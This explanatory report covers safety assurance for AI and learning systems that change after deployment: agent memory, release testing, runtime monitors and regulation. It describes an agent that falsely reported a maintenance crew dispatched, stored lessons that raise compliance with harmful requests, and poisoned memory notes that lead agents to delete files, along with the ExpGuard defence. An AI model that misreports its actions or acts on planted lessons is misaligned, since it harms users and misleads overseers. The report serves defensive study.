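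To test whether a longer prompt might also have distracted the models from their safety instructions, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. On the browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful requests with lessons it had gathered while working, 38% with the extra instructions and 37% with neither. The content of the lessons mattered much more than their length. Retrieving more lessons at a time also made the agents less safe.

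Part of the drop in safety came from greater competence. Human reviewers examined cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases on the household tasks, depending on the model, the main cause was that the lessons corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because of a formatting error, so its earlier safety score was partly accidental. Any method that makes such an agent more capable could have the same effect.

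The researchers added records of 50 harmful tasks, in which the agents had refused, complied, or done some of each, to the agents' stored experience. Records of compliance made the agents less safe. Records of refusal largely prevented the decline in safety, even when mixed with records of compliance, but the agents then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

As with the loading and broken-down school buses, the closest stored case can call for the opposite response. "Light the stove to boil water" and "light the stove and put the towel on it" are worded similarly, but the agent should refuse only the second. A record of that refusal might transfer better if it includes the reason, the towel, than if it notes only that the agent refused to light a stove. A separate check on actions, like the warehouse robot's shield, would also help.

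Shao and colleagues described similar risks in a 2025 study and called them "misevolution". Zhao and colleagues say that study documented how self-improving agents behave, whereas they looked for the cause. Their main advance is the comparison with extra instructions, since a decline in safety doesn't by itself show whether the lessons caused it.

### False records

The stored lessons in the previous case were all accurate, but an experience store can also contain false ones. An agent reads web pages, files and messages that its operator doesn't control, and it may turn a false statement in one of them into a lesson. The lesson outlasts its source, and when the agent retrieves it weeks later, it looks like the agent's own conclusion.

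*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a note in its memory that wrongly equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace. The agent turns the note into a lesson. When a user later asks it to delete temporary files and keep the project files, it follows the lesson and deletes both. An attacker could plant such a note, but a careless colleague could also write one.

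Whether a lesson does damage depends on the task. Emptying the workspace is correct when a project is over, so a filter can't identify a dangerous lesson from the lesson alone. ExpGuard therefore examines a lesson when the agent retrieves it for a particular task. It estimates the risk that the lesson will help an attacker and the risk that it will make the legitimate task fail, using a network that links the lesson, the actions and files it came from, and the current task.

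To train this predictor, the researchers ran the same task twice from the same saved state, once with the original lesson and once with a version whose instructions they had neutralised. They labelled the lesson risky if the attack succeeded only with the original or the task succeeded only with the neutralised version. When ExpGuard is in use, a language model rewrites any lesson whose predicted risk is too high, and ExpGuard assesses the new version. If several rewrites fail to lower the risk enough, ExpGuard withholds the lesson.

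ExpGuard found 69% to 76% of risky lessons across three benchmarks and three agent models when set to wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. The best alternative in each test found 13 to 22 percentage points fewer. If 100 of 1,000 retrieved lessons were risky, ExpGuard would catch about 72 of them but also flag 90 sound ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

The researchers also tested the whole process, including the rewriting, against three kinds of attack on three sets of tasks:

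| | No defence | With ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 45% to 72% | 9% to 27% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 19% to 44% | 60% to 71% |

These are large improvements, but an attack that succeeds 9% of the time is still a serious problem for an agent that can delete files or spend money. A stricter threshold reduces the risk, but the agent also completes fewer tasks. At the strictest setting, ExpGuard withheld every lesson, so no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 11% to 13% of its tasks. The checks also added about 10 seconds to each task on average.

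ExpGuard checks only lessons that the agent explicitly retrieves, so it misses memories that other software places directly in the agent's prompt. The tests used attacks adapted from earlier research, and an attacker who knew how ExpGuard works might succeed more often.

Deleting a false lesson may not repair the damage. If an agent used the lesson in 20 tasks and recorded something new after each, the store may contain 20 more lessons that depend on it. An operator can find them only if the store records where each lesson came from and which earlier lessons the agent was using at the time.

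### What a reviewer can catch

All four problems can also affect release learning. A police department can create a feedback loop by retraining its software once a month. The GPT-4o update went through OpenAI's normal review. A company that trains its next model on records of completed tasks could teach it the same readiness to act that Zhao and colleagues found in stored lessons. False records can enter a training set as well as a memory.

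Review helps most with false lessons. Anyone who knows the job can see that cleaning up doesn't mean deleting the project, but they have to read the lesson before the agent uses it, which could be on the very next task. Review helps less when the lessons come from harmless experience, because a reviewer could correctly approve each one and still miss the danger. Detecting it requires giving harmful requests to the agent with all its lessons in place and comparing its responses with those it gave before it had them.

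Reviewers can also easily overlook missing evidence. The records of a robot that abandoned the shortcut are accurate, but they don't show how later trips would have gone. Someone has to ask what the robot stopped trying and then arrange more trials. When the success signal is flawed, reviewers help only if they judge by a different standard and have the authority to stop the update. OpenAI's testers used a different standard but lacked that authority.

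Flawed signals and false records probably get worse fastest when no person reviews the updates, because each can reinforce itself. A model that flatters earns more approval, which trains it to flatter more. An agent that acts on a false lesson may write new lessons based on the result. One-sided evidence depends more on who decides what data to collect than on who approves the updates, so a company with careful reviewers can still have this problem if its system chooses all the data it learns from.

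## Testing, limiting and approving changes

Reviewers miss some bad updates, so a careful company adds more checks to each one. It examines the data, tests the new version, runs it silently beside the current one, installs it on a few units, monitors the results, and stays able to restore the previous version. Suppose a robotaxi company has retrained its cars to recognise short school buses because the current version drives past half of them while they are loading.

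### Checks before release

The company starts with the training data. Two people label each recording separately, and a third settles disagreements. Software checks for duplicates, faulty sensors, and clips that appear in both the training set and the test set. Engineers also record where each clip came from, so they can later remove everything from a bad source.

A random audit can miss mistakes in a rare category. If 100 of 100,000 recordings show short buses, an audit of 1,000 recordings will include about one. Auditing each category separately solves this problem for categories that are already defined. Audits also can't find errors in recordings that the cars never uploaded.

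Next, the company tests the new version on recordings and in simulation. Some tests cover short buses, including at night and from behind. Others repeat situations that the current version handles well, to check that the new version still does. Similar-looking vehicles need their own tests, because a car that has learned to wait behind short buses may start waiting behind hotel minibuses.

Tests become less informative when engineers use them to choose between candidates. Suppose ten candidates would each handle 95% of all situations correctly, and engineers test each on the same 400. By luck alone, the best will score about 96.7%. A second set of tests, kept for the final decision, gives a more accurate estimate. After several releases, the engineers will have adjusted their work to that set too, and they will need a new one.

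The company then runs the new version in *shadow mode*, where it receives live sensor data and computes actions while the current version controls the vehicle. Engineers review the situations in which the two versions' actions differ. If the actions differ in 0.2% of a million situations, the engineers have 2,000 to review.

Shadow mode tests the new version on real streets at almost no risk, but it can't show what would happen if the new version were in control. If the new version would have braked but the current one kept going, the next camera image shows what happened after the car kept going. Pedestrians and other drivers also react to what the current version does. Reviewing disagreements between the versions also misses any mistake they both make.

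### Release, monitoring and rollback

In a *staged release*, a few units get the new version first. Suppose the company has 3,000 cars, each of which meets five loading buses in a school week. If it updates 30 cars, they will meet 150 loading buses a week. A fault that affects 1 in 20 encounters will almost certainly appear in the first week, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 1.5% chance of appearing that week, even though it would occur about three times every two weeks across the whole fleet.

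The choice of cars matters as well. Thirty cars in a dry city reveal nothing about snow.

Staging also delays the correction of dangerous faults. If 5% of loading buses are short and the old version passes half of those, the other 2,970 cars will pass about 370 loading buses during each week of waiting. The company could shorten the trial, or keep cars with the old version away from bus routes until the trial ends.

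After the full release, the company monitors collisions, hard braking, requests for remote help and complaints. It has to decide in advance how large a rise should trigger action. Suppose the fleet normally makes four unexplained hard stops a week, and the company investigates any week with ten or more. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every two and a half years. If an update doubles the true rate to eight, an investigation will start after three and a half weeks on average. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

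Monitoring also depends on someone recording the right thing. A count of collisions would have missed Waymo's school-bus violations in Austin.

If the update turns out badly, the company can *roll back* to the last good version. It has to restore the maps, rules and thresholds along with the weights, because they all have to match. An experience store is a particular problem if the agent finds stored lessons by comparing lists of numbers. If the new network produced those lists, the old network may retrieve the wrong lessons.

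Rollback restores the old faults along with the old abilities, so the cars would go back to passing short buses. It also can't undo what has happened, such as the advice people received from OpenAI's flattering update. For a system that learns in operation, going back three weeks discards three weeks of useful lessons, unless the operator has kept a log and can repeat the learning without the bad records.

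### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a new version meets *n* loading buses and passes none of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean encounters. Each failure along the way raises the number:

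| Failures seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Simulation can supply the numbers cheaply, but the result is then a failure rate in the simulator.

Real encounters are rarely independent. Cars with the same software that pass the same bus stop every morning tend to succeed or fail together. A rough correction is:

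effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of encounters in each group and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 30,000 encounters in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of encounters is about 2,750, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Waymo's closed-lane failures clustered in this way. Regulators need to allow for such clustering when they judge a correction, as California's regulators will have to do before they lift the state's freeway ban.

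A record of clean encounters also applies only to the software version that produced it. The fleet of 3,000 cars meets 15,000 loading buses a week, so it needs two weeks to collect 30,000 clean encounters. If the company then changes the software, the strict approach is to restart the count from zero. Under that rule, a fleet that updated itself every school day would collect only 3,000 encounters per version, too few to establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

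After a small change, engineers can reuse some of the old evidence rather than waste effort collecting it all again. They can replay recorded encounters through the new version, although a replay stops being realistic once the car chooses a different action from the one recorded. They can also give old evidence less weight than new evidence. If a test requires 30,000 encounters and each old one counts as half a new one, 30,000 old encounters leave 15,000 to collect. But to set the weight, engineers have to judge how much the change matters, and they can be badly wrong. For example, old evidence about school buses would have been misleading after Waymo's August 2025 release.

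The best reason to keep relying on evidence from before a change is that the change can't affect the part of the system that prevents accidents. That part therefore has to stay the same when the rest of the system changes.

### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* pairs a learned controller, which normally runs the system, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor checks a few measurements, and if they leave the permitted limits, it switches to the simple controller until conditions are safe again. Unlike the warehouse robot's shield, which replaced single actions, runtime assurance temporarily replaces the whole controller.

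*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses a water heater as an example. The danger is water that leaves the tank at more than 90 °C for longer than 2 seconds. A separate monitor measures the temperature and, above 90 °C, closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds. The controller that sets the heat can then change in any way, provided that it can't interfere with the monitor.

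The handover from the learned controller must come early enough for the valve to close before the water reaches 90 °C. If the valve takes 3 seconds to close and the water can warm by 4 °C a second, the water can warm by 12 °C in that time, so the monitor must act at 78 °C. A lower threshold is safer, but it interrupts the learned controller more often.

This protection covers only the danger that engineers thought of. *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause a fatal lung disease, multiply in lukewarm water. A controller that learned to save energy by holding the tank at 40 °C would let them grow, and the monitor would never act because the water would stay well below 90 °C. Engineers could add a lower limit once they knew about the bacteria. The monitor could also miss scalding water if its only thermometer failed, or if the learned controller supplied the reading.

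Choosing the fallback also requires categorizing the danger, because no single action is safe in every situation on the road. Stopping, for example, is wrong for a car on a railway crossing or in rising water. The design works so well in the heater because cutting the power is safe in every case the engineers considered.

### Safeguards that learn

If fixed safeguards miss new dangers, an obvious response is to let the safeguards learn as well. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, tested this on agents built on language models. The model that does the tasks stays frozen, while two safeguards around it change:

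- a set of written safety materials, including lessons, procedures and permissions, which the system revises after every task;
- a *guard*, a smaller model that judges whether proposed actions are safe, which the system retrains less often on the record of its past judgements.

In one task, a user reported power cuts in the northern part of a city. The agent noted that it didn't know which grid served that area, but tried to send a maintenance crew to one grid anyway. It then reported that the crew was on its way, although its own check showed no dispatch. The system then wrote a lesson that an agent shouldn't change critical infrastructure when it has noticed an unresolved ambiguity, and another that it should report what its checks actually show.

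The main test used a stream of 1,024 tasks, some with ordinary hazards and others with attacks on the agent. The written materials changed throughout, and the guard was ready for retraining after 512 tasks.

| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 23% |
| Fixed guard only | 28% | 27% |
| SafeCoEvo, nothing learns | 28% | 44% |
| SHE, an earlier method that learns | 24% | 64% |
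| SafeCoEvo, only the written materials learn | 18% | 75% |
| SafeCoEvo, both learn | 14% | 76% |

The learning safeguards halved the rate of unsafe outcomes without making the agent refuse more work. Most of the gain came from the written materials, which a person can read and edit.

Cheng and colleagues then froze the safeguards and tried them on 300 separate tasks. The results differed sharply between attacks and ordinary hazards:

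| Version of SafeCoEvo | Ordinary hazards: unsafe | Completed | Attacks: unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing had learned | 17% | 73% | 20% | 2% |
| Both had learned, guard trained on 512 tasks | 23% | 68% | 0% | 88% |
| Both had learned, guard trained on 1,024 tasks | 17% | 72% | 0% | 85% |

Learning greatly reduced unsafe outcomes from attacks. None occurred in 200 tasks, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or higher if similar attacks tend to succeed together. On ordinary hazards, learning showed no benefit and may have done harm, since the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%. With only 100 such tasks, that rise could easily be chance.

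More training didn't always help. In a separate validation test, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 18.5% to 6.6% by the 13th round of guard training and then rose again, although the training loss stayed low. The researchers used validation tasks that the guard had not trained on to choose the 13th-round version. A system that retrains its own guard would also need such tasks, and someone would have to keep them current.

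After each task, the system also received reliable feedback from the benchmark's official scoring on whether the outcome was safe. A deployed agent would have to rely on users, logs or another model for this feedback, and false feedback could teach the guard to approve dangerous actions. An attacker might then try to corrupt the feedback instead of attacking the agent directly.

A guard that changes creates a new risk, because it is no longer the one that engineers tested. The training includes a penalty for moving far from the original guard, which limits drift but doesn't prevent it. A company could reduce the risk further by putting each new version of the guard through the same release steps as any other update, and by keeping a few fixed limits outside the guard's control, such as a ban on deleting backups.

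### Four types of self-adaptation

A *safety case* is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its job. Engineers traditionally write it before deployment. Diemert and Weber worked out what engineers have to show when the system changes itself. They divided such a system into a *managed system* that does the job, such as the heater, and a *managing system* that monitors it and changes its settings. They sorted the changes into four types.

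| Type | What can change | What the safety case must show | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-interference | Nothing that affects a safety-critical function | The change can't interfere with those functions | A separate monitor cuts the power above 90 °C |
| I: static assurance | Safety-critical settings, within a set that engineers defined and proved safe before deployment | The system uses only those settings, each is safe in all permitted conditions, and switching between them is safe | Ten tested controller settings |
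| II: constrained assurance | Settings defined in advance, each safe only under certain conditions | Each setting is safe under its conditions, the system uses no others, and switching is safe. During operation: the conditions hold, and the system handles any breach safely or a breach is improbable | An aggressive setting for fast water below 2 °C |
| III: dynamic assurance | Settings that nobody listed in advance | The design is reasonably safe on the evidence before deployment, the system's own method of checking changes is suitable, it rejects changes that fail, it makes changes safely, and it responds to warning signs. During operation: evidence for each change, and monitoring data | A neural network that rewrites its own weights |

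The safety case stays the same after deployment for Types 0 and I, but part of it changes with the system for Types II and III. For instance, before the heater adopts the cold-water setting, it measures the incoming water for a long period, confirms that the water is fast and cold, and records the evidence and the new limits on where the heater may operate.

Under Diemert and Weber's definition, each Type II change must add to those limits, which prevents the system from granting itself wider permissions. But when the water warms up in spring, the sensible response is to return to the cautious original setting, which removes a limit. Read literally, the definition excludes that step, so engineers would have to justify it separately.

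The Type III heater tests each new network in a set of simulated scenarios before using it. It then tracks how long the water stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If the total passes 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller. The safety argument is weaker than for the other types because the simulations can miss a danger. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty will remain.

Systems that learn can be of different types. A system that learns which of ten proven settings works best is Type I, because even its worst choice is safe. The warehouse robot that adjusts its estimate of its braking strength is also Type I if engineers have shown that every value in the permitted range is safe. A robotaxi that retrained its own driving network would be Type III. Putting a fixed monitor around that network could move it to Type 0, but only for dangers that the monitor detects and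 can prevent. A guard that learns, as in SafeCoEvo, can't support a Type 0 argument by itself, because it also changes.

The types are useful mainly because they show engineers how to make a change easier to justify. Engineers can reduce the number of possible settings until they can test them all, or separate the change from whatever prevents accidents. The evidence for the types is slight. Diemert and Weber illustrate them only with the imaginary heater, which they say isn't enough to show that the types work in general. They add that a real heater would probably just use a monitor.

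Some software can update its own safety case. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu et al., 2017) describes a method in which engineers write part of the case before deployment and the system fills in the rest with new evidence each time it adapts. According to Diemert and Weber, the developers demonstrated the method on an underwater vehicle and a stock-trading platform, mostly for reliability and performance rather than safety.

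### Medical devices in the United States

A company that significantly changes an approved medical device must normally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it obtain approval for certain changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make each change in the plan without another application.

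Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. Its plan could cover retraining for a third make, and would state how many new X-rays the company will test, the lowest acceptable accuracy on both the new and the old scanners, and what happens if a version fails. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it. Detecting pneumonia as well would need a new application because it is a different task.

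A plan therefore works well for improving the membership test of an existing category, but it can't easily cover a category that nobody foresaw. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help companies tell which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan can also cover updates that the software makes automatically. The FDA then approves the update procedure without seeing the weights it will produce, much as a Type III safety case depends on the system's method of checking itself. Safety then depends on whether the plan's tests would catch a bad update.

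The guidance sets out a procedure but doesn't compare patients' outcomes under advance plans with those under repeated applications, so it gives no evidence that devices updated under a plan are as safe as devices updated through repeated applications. The argument for the plans is plausible: they save time while keeping the FDA's review of how a company will test its changes.

### The EU AI Act

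The EU's AI Act places its strictest product duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. If these systems keep learning after release, Article 15 requires their providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and the patrol software that learned from its own patrols had one. A related rule, quoted in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, requires providers to examine training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

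Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation aren't substantial modifications.

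If a recruitment tool that learns every week from employers' decisions ranks one group too low, employers interview fewer people from that group, and the next week's data contain fewer successful hires from it. The provider has to counter this feedback loop, for example by including some applicants the tool didn't choose. The provider can document weekly retraining in advance, with limits on accuracy and bias. Using the tool to decide whom to dismiss would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

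These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review), and the date for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules apply (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). That guidance matters a great deal for learning systems because the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a future change.

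No provider has had to comply with the approach yet, so nobody can know whether it works. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. This may encourage providers to release early and avoid later redesigns, even useful ones. It is unclear whether years of small learned updates would add up to a significant design change.

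Cars and aircraft fall largely outside these procedures, because the Act leaves them to the laws of their own sectors.

### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the most cautious approach of the three. Its 2024 concept paper introduces *learning assurance*, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on new data and under difficult conditions. The paper also limits where companies can use machine learning. EASA assigns aircraft software a level based on how serious a failure could be, descending from A for catastrophic failures. At first, it will accept models trained on labelled data only below level B, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D.

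In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). According to *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, a post on the trade blog 120magl, the proposal excludes systems that learn during operation and those whose failure could be catastrophic. If the final rules keep the exclusion for learning during operation, they will provide no route for approving learning in flight. Developers could still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version for approval, with controls on which version each aircraft carries and monitoring for declining performance.

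In June 2026, EASA opened for comment a further draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. A developer can finish reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the policy before asking for approval, so adding this method may be only a small step towards learning in operation.

EASA attributes its limits partly to a lack of operating experience and says it will revisit them as experience grows. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, developers could gather some of that experience in "shadow operations", much like a robotaxi company's shadow mode. Every trouble-free hour would count towards the same version if the model were frozen, but a model that learned in flight would have changed slightly by the time it landed.
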